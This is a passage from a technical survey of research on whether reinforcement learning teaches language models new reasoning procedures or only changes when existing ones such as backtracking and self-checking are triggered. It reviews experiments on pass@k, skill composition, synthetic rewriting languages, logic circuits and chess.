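*What RL Brings to Reasoning* shows how far such judgment can go without vectors. It compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO. The base model writes the solution, but the trained model's token is used wherever the two models prefer different tokens, which happens at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, the base model averaged 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gap. Since replacing so few tokens works this well, the vectors' 76% recovery can't by itself establish that the base model had the routines. Their success is still somewhat more informative, because vectors transmit less than whole words do.

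The same experiments suggest that training teaches a model more than when to act. The base model's confidence is a good predictor of where training will change the next token most. But taking the base model's top choice at the points of disagreement, after an opening word copied from the trained model, gave 14.7%, well short of the mixture. So the base model has some information about where the important decisions are but lacks the right choice at those points. Most of the choices also don't look like checking. In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had always failed, three quarters of the replaced tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "wait" made up under 3%.

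*What RL Brings to Reasoning* suggests a more direct test of the claim about timing. The test would keep only the replacements that introduce reflection, at the positions the trained model chooses, and compare the result with a rule that inserts reflection equally often at other positions. If only the first helped, the benefit would have to come from the timing.

### Evidence from where models backtrack

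If reinforcement learning improves the trigger, trained models should backtrack in better places, which we can test without building a hybrid. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compares a model before and after further training, using 100 attempts at each of 80 physics problems. Reinforcement learning barely changed the overall amount of backtracking, but reduced it from 31.4 to 27.7 on failed attempts and increased it on successful ones. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it on both.

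This looks like better timing, but part of the shift could arise because the trained model solves harder problems. Solutions to harder problems contain more backtracking, so the average for successful attempts would rise even if the model backtracked as much as before on each problem. The starting model was also already able to reason at length, so the experiment shows how further training adjusts a trigger for backtracking, not how a base model acquires one.

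*BODHI* (2026) avoids this difficulty by placing models in the same set of about 2,500 dead ends, positions from which they can reach the goal only by reversing their last move. A distilled version of Qwen3-8B gave the reversing move zero probability in 2,422 of them. A version trained with reinforcement learning did so in 1,824, which is fewer but still most of the dead ends. When *BODHI* inserted an irrelevant step into a mathematical solution, the models trained with reinforcement learning also recovered more often than their distilled counterparts, by 4 to 7 percentage points for three models and 29 for Qwen2.5-32B.

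Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied a case in which the backtracking and self-verification routines were certainly present before reinforcement learning. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode and a direct-answer mode, which differ only in the prompt. On 90 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B scored 74% in thinking mode and 17% in direct mode. Training it with GRPO in direct mode raised its accuracy in that mode to 43% and increased the number of reflective words and phrases per response from 1.3 to 13.0.

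Training had mostly reopened Qwen3's access to a way of working it had learned in earlier training on reasoning, although someone who saw only the direct mode could easily have concluded that the model had newly learned to reflect. Zhu and colleagues took the small part of the activations that distinguishes the two modes, eight dimensions per layer, and reset it to its values before training. This removed 75% of the gain. When they exaggerated the change that training had made to the weights, the model began to write the marker that closes a block of thinking, even though no such block was open. Its accuracy climbed to 72% but never passed the 74% of the original thinking mode. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can change only what triggers a behavior, but not that it does so in a base model.

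### A gate between error detection and backtracking

*Backtracking is Decorative*, an ICML 2026 paper, traces what triggers an interruption such as "Wait" or "Actually" in one model trained with reinforcement learning. A gate combines signals from a sensor and from an evaluator, which estimates whether the current line of work is correct. The gate then drives an output stage that writes the interrupting word. The base model already has every part except the gate, which reinforcement learning adds.

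No small set of directions captures the gate. Reproducing it in the base model takes interventions across many dimensions, not just a few steering vectors. If distillation builds a similar gate, this would explain why Ward and colleagues found a relevant signal in Llama-3.1-8B but couldn't make the model backtrack. A diffuse gate is also consistent with the success of a dozen vectors in the hybrids, because there the reasoning model supplied the gate. In Qwen3, however, eight dimensions per layer were enough to produce most of the gain, presumably because earlier training had already given the model a compact switch between modes.

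The timing fits this account. The model selects an interruption before it writes the interrupting word. Similarly, the best vectors in Llama came from the previous sentence. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* provides independent support. Simple classifiers that read a model's activations predicted up to 47% of the backtracking one step ahead, with false alarms on 5% of the other steps. But only 3–10% of steps were backtracking. If 5% were, about two thirds of the alarms would be false, so the activations predict backtracking only roughly.

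*Backtracking is Decorative* takes its title from a further experiment, which removed the internal signal that drives the interruptions. Backtracking fell by roughly half, but accuracy didn't change, in several model families and on both mathematical and other problems. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning raises accuracy through the visible interruptions. Some of them may still matter, since the half that remained could include the useful ones. The tracing of the four parts, unlike the removal experiment, rests on one model.

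Detecting an error and announcing it may have different effects in any case. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) derives a direction from solutions with planted arithmetic errors. Steering against it lowered accuracy in all four models tested, so weakening the models' critical response seems to do harm that reducing the interruptions doesn't. Steering toward it helped only modestly, possibly because a constant push also leads a model to revise steps that were right. (How far written checking improves answers in general is a separate question.)

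### Changes to the routine itself

Reinforcement learning may also alter how a model checks its work. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with R1-Zero's method. The trained model tries one combination after another and labels each either "this works" or "not" followed by the number it got. To choose a label, it has to compare its result with the target in the prompt, which makes the check unusually easy to trace.

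The network has 576 attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Lee and colleagues found 33 that attend to the target when the model reaches a correct answer. Switching off just three of them made the trained model reject correct solutions and keep searching indefinitely. The base model could also do the task when given five worked examples in the same format. Switching off all 33 heads disrupted the base model's checking almost completely, but switching off the same three had only a partial effect.

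The base model already checked its answers with much the same components, and Lee and colleagues suggest that training strengthened the mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. But they chose the three heads for their effect in the trained model, and selecting heads by a different method yielded other small groups. The base model might also have an equally small group that controls the check, but they didn't look for one. Comparing a number with one in the prompt is also about the simplest check there is, so a base model that can do it might still be unable to check a proof.

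### What counts as new if the trigger is new

If the base model already has an error signal and a way of starting over, and training connects them, only the connection is new. This is composition, in the terms used earlier, if the base model could not reliably make the connection before. Often it already could to some degree. The Olmo 3 base model, for example, already wrote "wait" more often after errors, so reinforcement learning improved an existing trigger, which is closer to selection. Showing that a trigger is newly learned therefore requires measuring how closely the base model's backtracking already follows its errors.

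A better trigger can also let the trained model find solutions that the base model would almost never produce. Suppose a problem requires five well-placed backtracks and the base model makes each with a probability of 10%. It will make all five about once in 100,000 attempts. If training raises each probability to 90%, the trained model will make all five in 59% of attempts. The base model already had every routine, but few researchers would draw enough samples to see it produce the whole solution.

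For this reason, learning only when to use existing routines can be a larger change than it sounds. A computer program adds no instructions to the processor that runs it, but it can implement a new algorithm by determining which existing instructions run and in what order. A trigger that restarts the reasoning after a failed check adds little to the routines it calls, but one that tracks which approaches have failed and chooses the next accordingly would amount to a search procedure. Outcome reward would have shaped that procedure around whatever led to a correct final answer, so the trigger matters for questions about a model's goals as well as its skill. The hybrids can't show which kind of trigger training produced, because they use the trained model's trigger in full.

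## Whether written checking and backtracking affect the answer

A trigger that restarts the reasoning after a failed check could drive a real search, but only if the check's result affects the answer. A model might settle on an answer immediately and then write several paragraphs of doubts and alternatives because its training text looked like that. The text would resemble a search, but it would be weak evidence of optimization in the trace because the answer wouldn't depend on it.

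A check is functional if what the model does next depends on the result. Suppose a model multiplies 30 by 4 a second time and gets 120 again. Nothing visible changes, but the check is still functional if a result of 130 would have sent the model back to look for a mistake. The best test is to change the result of the check, or the work it examines, and see what the model does next. The planted-error test on Olmo 3 came close to this, but it recorded only whether a marker such as "wait" followed. Reading the trace can't settle whether a check is functional, and neither can deleting the check, because a correct solution stays correct without it.

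### Which behaviors accompany correct answers

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models, which they call "thinking" models, with ordinary instruction-tuned models. They tested 15 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, three of them with images, and had GPT-4o label nine behaviors in 15,282 traces. For each behavior b they calculated its lift:

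lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Three behaviors were much more common in thinking models. These models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of their responses, compared with 3–15% for the other models. They tested hypotheses in 22–52%, compared with 4–18%, and expressed uncertainty in 25–85%, compared with 4–28%. On the text benchmarks, the lift was 12.4 points for self-correction, 1.0 for hypothesis testing and −13.9 for uncertainty.

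Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this difference. A version of Olmo 3 fine-tuned on reasoning traces, without reinforcement learning, corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1.0% for its instruction-tuned counterpart.

Lift doesn't measure a causal effect. A model expresses more doubt and gets more answers wrong on hard problems, so doubt would have a negative lift even if it did no harm. To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems and compared traces of the same problem. The table gives the difference in accuracy between traces with and without each behavior, for the thinking and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B.

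| Behavior | Thinking | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning | +0.305 | +0.518 |
| Self-correction | +0.267 | +0.078 |
| Hypothesis testing | +0.048 | +0.028 |
| Expressed uncertainty | +0.006 | −0.094 |

In the thinking model, traces with self-correction were right about 27 percentage points more often than other traces of the same problem, even though a model usually has to make a mistake before it can correct one. Expressing uncertainty made almost no difference. But GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labeled the traces, so it may have been more likely to label a change as a correction, or confidence as justified, when the final answer was right.

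Nyandwi and colleagues also measured recovery, the share of traces with at least one labeled failure (such as an invalid inference) that still end in a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Thinking, % | Instruction-tuned, % |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8 | 17.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1 | 24.5 |
| VisualPuzzles (visual reasoning) | 23.0 | 8.4 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 45.9 | 47.5 |
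| MMMU (visual knowledge) | 32.9 | 33.8 |

Among traces with a failure, accuracy was 39 points higher in those that also had self-correction. But failures include skipping necessary steps and reaching the right answer by wrong reasoning, so a "recovery" doesn't always mean the model repaired anything. This probably explains the reversal on LogiQA2, where the instruction-tuned models took more shortcuts, which often worked.

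### Reflection after a first answer

If checking often corrects wrong answers, a model's final answers should be correct much more often than its first ones. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every line that proposed an answer, and counted the text after the first such line as reflection.

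That text made up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 points. More than 90% of the reflections kept the previous answer, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some of the reflections that kept the answer may have been working checks that found no error, but others repeated a wrong answer. In the models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, a wrong answer was followed by a right one only about 4–6% of the time.

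*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the term "self-affirmation reflections" for passages that only endorse the previous step. It found that models were less confident in the opening words of these passages than in those of other reflections, so a model may already be close to skipping them.

Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by 5.8 points. When a small classifier allowed more reflection on questions likely to need it, the average loss shrank to 2.9 points and the token saving fell to 24.5%.

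Reinforcement learning barely made these late checks more useful. Kang and colleagues compared two models, both already trained on reasoning traces, before and after reinforcement learning. In the smaller model, better first answers raised accuracy by 7.7 points and late checks raised it by 0.1. In the larger model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

However, a model may abandon several approaches before it proposes its first answer, and this method counts all of that backtracking as part of the first answer. On harder problems, the first answer also comes later in the trace. The experiment therefore shows that rechecking a finished answer adds little, but it doesn't show how much backtracking helps the model reach that answer.

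### Banning the words and adding them

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) made it nearly impossible for models to write "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and more than a dozen similar words, including "but", "check" and "verify". This ban on reflective words covers the whole trace, including the part before the first answer. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the ban.

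| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16% |

A year of AIME has only 30 problems, so changes of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. Still, these models clearly needed the reasoning but not the words. When Wang and colleagues instead prompted QwQ-32B to skip its thinking, under a tighter length limit, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 46.7%.

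The models still checked their work under the ban. In one solution, Qwen3-32B discarded an invalid root and substituted its result into both original equations, but it no longer derived the same algebra five times. Smaller Qwen3 models trained by distillation did worse, losing more than 12 points on AIME 2025. They may have learned to check only in their teacher's phrasing, or smaller models may have more errors to catch. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the distilled models were also the smaller ones.

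d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied both spontaneous and prompted reconsideration. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and had GPT-4o look for changes of strategy in more than a million traces. It found them in only 6.31%. In the smallest model, mathematical solutions with such a change were right 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the rest. Even after adjusting for the problem and the sampling temperature, a change of strategy went with about 8 points lower accuracy.

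The studies measured different things in different models, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 27-point advantage for self-correction in Qwen3-4B. A model may abandon a whole strategy when its solution is going badly, but correct a step when it has found the problem. The smallest model also improved little with training, from 31% to 35% on MATH-500. The detector probably missed many revisions, since it required an explicit cue and flagged fewer than 5% of R1's traces.

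Adding a cue helped more. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the smallest model again on each problem with a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider" appended. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right ones becoming wrong. About 23% of answers changed in each group, so accuracy rose because two thirds of the answers were wrong to begin with. Some answers would also have changed on any second run. A functional check should mostly leave right answers alone.

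### Revision without any words

Models can also revise an answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly passes its activations through the same group of layers before producing a word. Because its training varied the number of passes, its output layers can turn the activations after any pass into a prediction. This lets researchers track the probability of each option on a multiple-choice question through 30 passes.

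Cui and Ye counted a revision when one option led for at least three passes, then another led for at least three and became the final answer. Revisions occurred in 32% of cases on 260 questions, each presented with its options in 25 different orders. For example, on a question about how to classify starfish, the model's leading option changed from "fish" to "echinoderm".

In 72% of revisions, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. With three wrong options, chance would give about 33%. The new answer was correct in 52% of revisions. Cui and Ye also report 34% higher accuracy when the model revised. This must be a relative difference, implying roughly 39% accuracy without revision, since a gap of 34 points would put accuracy without revision below random guessing.

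The revisions seem to depend on the question. The model explored for 54% more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when Cui and Ye replaced them with unrelated ones. But the higher accuracy is again a correlation, and an ordinary language model can't loop through its layers like this before each word. The experiment therefore shows that revision doesn't require text, but not that QwQ or Qwen3 revises silently when it can't write "wait".

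### Changing one step at a time

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether individual checks are functional. They made small changes to the numbers in one step, told the model to answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for a step is the average size of the two changes:

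score = ½ × (|P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)|)

Here y is the original answer, C is the earlier steps, s is the step in question, and a prime marks the altered version. Without the second term, a step could look useless just because the earlier steps already contain the same information.

On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps mostly preserved its accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

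Some of the low-scoring steps were correct checks that came after steps with altered numbers. The model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers. Steering its activations at the check, using the difference between high- and low-scoring steps, got the model to use the check and give the right answer in up to 51% of these cases.

Forcing an immediate answer, however, misses one of the main things backtracking can do, which is to change what the model writes next. "Let's try another approach" contains no result that could change an immediate answer, but it may change the reasoning that follows. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied two measures to the same traces. When they forced an answer after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. When they let the model continue, sampling 100 completions with the sentence and 100 without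 it, the final answer depended most on sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty (a category that includes backtracking).

For the second measure, they compared the distribution of final answers after the original sentence with the distribution after replacements that meant something different. This is good evidence that some written backtracking directs the rest of the solution, but it comes from only 20 traces on ten problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time. A single sentence can affect the answer more on these problems than on easy ones, because the outcome is less certain.

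### How the task changes the result

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of task difficulty in R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probes could often identify the answer almost from the start, well before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed.

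In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. So R1 reconsiders more when its answer is unsettled, but it still does so occasionally when it isn't.

Whether a particular reconsideration changes the answer is less clear. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe's prediction, which suggests that the model sometimes writes down a change that has already happened. That pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. The results also depended heavily on how many steps Boppana and colleagues included in the comparison.

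Inducing backtracking helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) changed only the first word of reasoning traces from distilled versions of R1. Starting with "Okay" usually produced a long trace with checking and backtracking, while "To" usually produced a short, direct one. Enforcing backtracking improved performance on base 7 arithmetic by up to 60%, but the direct style did better on factual questions such as the capital of France. When the first word was not forced, the models tended to use the less suitable style for each task. The first word changes the length and structure of the whole trace, so backtracking may not account for all of the benefit in arithmetic.

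The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. A model banned from writing "wait" can still revise in other ways, and cutting a trace at its first answer removes mostly repetition. Neither change prevents a model from dropping a bad approach early in a hard problem, which is where the resampling experiment found large effects. Suppressing a model's internal signal for interruptions halved its backtracking without lowering accuracy, perhaps because most of the backtracking that disappeared was late or redundant. Tests for optimization in a trace should therefore use problems the model can't answer immediately, and check whether changing the outcome of an attempt changes which option the model tries next.

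## When reinforcement learning builds procedures the base model lacked

A model that searches in its reasoning trace could have learned the whole procedure from text, or reinforcement learning could have assembled it from smaller parts. The best evidence for assembly comes from 2026 experiments in which trained models solved problems that their starting versions rarely or never solved in a thousand tries. The debate began in 2025 with evidence against this second explanation.

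### Base models catch up when they get more tries

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were clearly better with one sample per problem, but with tens or hundreds of samples the starting models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 samples per problem.

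The table follows one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, with scores in percent on competition problems.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 450 training steps, the model solved its training problems on a single try four times as often as before, but given 256 tries per problem, it solved slightly fewer of them. Both can happen because training concentrates the model's tries on one approach. Suppose the base model solves a hard problem once in 100 tries, which gives it a 92% chance of at least one success in 256. If training shifts the model toward a more common but wrong approach and its success rate drops to one in 1,000, that chance falls to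 23%.

On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its zero-RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models. They suggest that there are so many possible texts that a sample unlike what the model learned to produce in pretraining almost always fails, so training discourages it. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1 by fine-tuning on its traces outperformed its base model at every k, the number of samples per problem.

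A later, smaller-scale result is consistent with this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 samples. However, the base model's average success rate on these problems was already 23.5% per sample, so they weren't hard cases.

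### Right answers from wrong reasoning

At large k, a model can also succeed by luck. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful solutions to the problems that were hardest for it. On AIME 2024, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning for five of six problems, excluding a seventh as ambiguous.

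In one solution they print as correct, the base model backtracks twice after reaching impossible results, then arrives at the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors cancel. It adds four numbers to 1,924 when the sum is 2,024, and subtracts 805 when it should subtract 905. The method is sound, but a strict grader would reject the solution because of these errors.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure than pass@k, called chain-of-thought (CoT) Pass@K, or CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same estimator but counts a sample as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

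Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a zero-RL version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found valid solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

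This weakens the original claim for hard mathematics, but only partly. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning, with only some checks by hand, and it had to reject incomplete reasoning as well as wrong reasoning, so a base model that skipped steps could lose credit for a solution it had found. The starting models also caught up in programming, where luck can't explain the results because a program has to pass every test.

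### Longer training

The reinforcement learning runs may have been too short to produce anything new. ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote the ProRL paper, rechecked its models with 1,024 to 16,384 samples per question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did. Out of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model gained 48 and lost 175. The gains were about 6% of the questions the starting model never solved, and the losses were about 7% of those it did solve. Chance can move a borderline question in either direction, but it wouldn't produce so many more losses than gains.

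Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, including ARC-1D and one version of graph coloring, the first ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of samples tested. On a harder coloring task, it raised single-try accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 tries, so even an improvement that large can be amplification.

A weaker version of ProRL's claim holds. Long training does let the model solve some new problems, but only a few, and it makes the model worse elsewhere. ProRL also started from a distilled model, so its comparison measures what reinforcement learning adds after the model has already learned a great deal from R1's traces.

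### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that benchmark averages can hide new skills. These averages include both problems that the base model can solve given enough attempts, where training can only improve reliability, and problems it never solves. To study the second kind, they invented 25 string operations with meaningless names such as func_16. One operation removes repeated neighboring characters, and another puts brackets around each character. Applying them in that order to "aab" gives "ab" and then "«a»«b»".

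Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each string operation separately, then applied GRPO to problems that combined two operations, rewarding only the correct final string. The tests used operations that the model had never combined in training. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three operations and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Reinforcement learning on single operations left accuracy near zero on both kinds of problem, and fine-tuning on correct solutions to the two-operation problems hardly helped. The skill also carried over to the game Countdown. A model that could already do the game's basic steps, but had been trained to combine only string operations, reached 35% on problems that required combining those steps.

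Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama's pretraining must have included plenty of nested functions. The model may already have had a general ability to combine operations, which reinforcement learning only brought out. Its starting accuracy of 5% on three operations is consistent with this.

Other studies narrow the conditions under which this works. *OMEGA* (2025), published before Yuan and colleagues' paper, found that models trained on separate mathematical skills mostly failed to combine them. Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to training that never rewards combinations. But rewarding combinations isn't enough on its own. Krishnamurthy and colleagues and Qu both found cases in which models that knew every part learned nothing from combined problems they never solved.

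When a model succeeds at some combinations of skills, reinforcement learning improves its ability to combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, similarly found that models playing Countdown learned to build arithmetic expressions with structures absent from their training. The models mastered shallow, balanced expressions first and remained unreliable on some lopsided ones.

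Training a model to imitate finished combinations of skills before reinforcement learning can hurt its generalization. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) prepared two versions of a small Llama model for reinforcement learning. One imitated finished combinations, and the other practiced only the separate skills. After reinforcement learning, the version that had imitated combinations scored higher on familiar kinds of problem (83.8% versus 74.9%) but lower on the hardest test of generalization (17.1% versus 36.9%).

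### A language whose rules are all known

To rule out hidden help from pretraining, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch using only their artificial rewriting language. The language has 20 symbols, each of which can expand into one to three longer strings. A contraction reverses an expansion. During pretraining, the model saw long chains of random expansions and contractions, applied one at a time.

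During reinforcement learning, the model then had to contract a long word, line by line, to a single target symbol. It earned 1 point if its lines were properly formed and ended on the target. The reward didn't depend on whether each line followed the rules of the language, so an invalid shortcut could also earn the point.

The difficulty comes from a 256-token limit. At level 1, the model can stay within the limit by contracting one string at a time. Each further level adds one step, so from level 2 upward the model has to find a shorter method.

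Suppose the rules say that "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a". Reducing "bae" then takes two lines:

1. "bae" becomes "bc", because "ae" contracts to "c".
2. "bc" becomes "a".

A macro does both contractions at once and writes "a" directly after "bae". The step is valid because the rules give the same result through "bc", but the pretraining data contains no examples of it. A parallel shortcut performs two unrelated contractions in one line. If "dff" contracts to "b", then "dffae" can become "bc" in one line. Abdulsalam and colleagues call any other departure from the rules spurious. They can classify every line the model writes because they know the whole language.

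The table gives the pretrained model's pass@k, in percent, on 16 new problems at each level.

| k | Overall | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.25 | 50.0 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 13.75 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 17.5 | 62.5 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 tries. The pretrained model scored zero on those levels in the table, though its average success rate there could still be as high as about one in 11,000. The stronger evidence is that reinforcement learning used only problems from levels 1 to 3, so training never sampled a solution at level 4 or 5 and can't have amplified one. The model must have carried over shortcuts it learned on easier problems.

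Training first made single contractions more reliable, and the shortcuts came later. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and overtook single contractions around iteration 12,500, and parallel shortcuts followed. By the end, most of the macros in the model's solutions were ones it had already used at earlier checkpoints, so it had built a stable repertoire.

Fine-tuning on the model's own successful solutions improved results faster at first, but the gains then leveled off. It also produced many shortcuts, most of them invalid, as one would expect from a method that copies successful solutions whole and never compares them with failures.

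Whether the model developed shortcuts still depended on pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how heavily the pretraining data weighted contractions over expansions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, equal weights give the contraction a 1 in 4 chance, while a fourfold weight gives it 4 in 7. A higher weight also produces longer runs of contractions. With low weights, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. A control with a higher overall share of contractions but shorter runs did little better. So the model seems to have needed practice at the long procedure before reinforcement learning could shorten it.

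Every macro had to appear in some sample before the reward could favor it, which a defender of amplification can cite as support. But discovery of new macros peaked around iteration 10,000, when the model generating the samples was no longer the pretrained one. If "amplification" covers that whole process, it no longer implies that the base model could already carry out the resulting procedures.

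### Shortcuts in Boolean circuits

A small model working with arbitrary symbols might just memorize rewarded strings, so Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which Qwen3-4B had to simplify circuits of logic gates. For example, a circuit might compute A XOR (B XOR B), where XOR gives 1 only when its two inputs differ. Step-by-step simplification turns B XOR B into 0 and then A XOR 0 into A, while a macro replaces the whole expression with A in one step.

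The gate names were replaced with unfamiliar tokens to keep Qwen from relying on what it had read about logic. Fine-tuning taught it what each token did and how to remove one gate at a time. With a limit of 128 tokens, the fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 tries per circuit. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and none contained an invalid step.

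The table gives the trained model's record with four shortcuts on new circuits. Fine-tuning had demonstrated none of them.

| Shortcut | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variables differed from circuit to circuit, so the model had learned operations rather than fixed strings. It also extended these operations to the third shortcut. In all of the first three shortcuts, part of the expression always has the same value, so the model can drop it. The model never used the fourth shortcut, absorption, which works for a different reason.

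### Rare moves in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations, branch by branch, before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO, rewarding a model only if it played every move of a puzzle's solution correctly.

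For each position, Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning. If training only sharpened the model's preferences, each new probability would be proportional to the old one raised to a fixed power, and the ranking of moves would stay the same. The data fit this pattern only moderately well.

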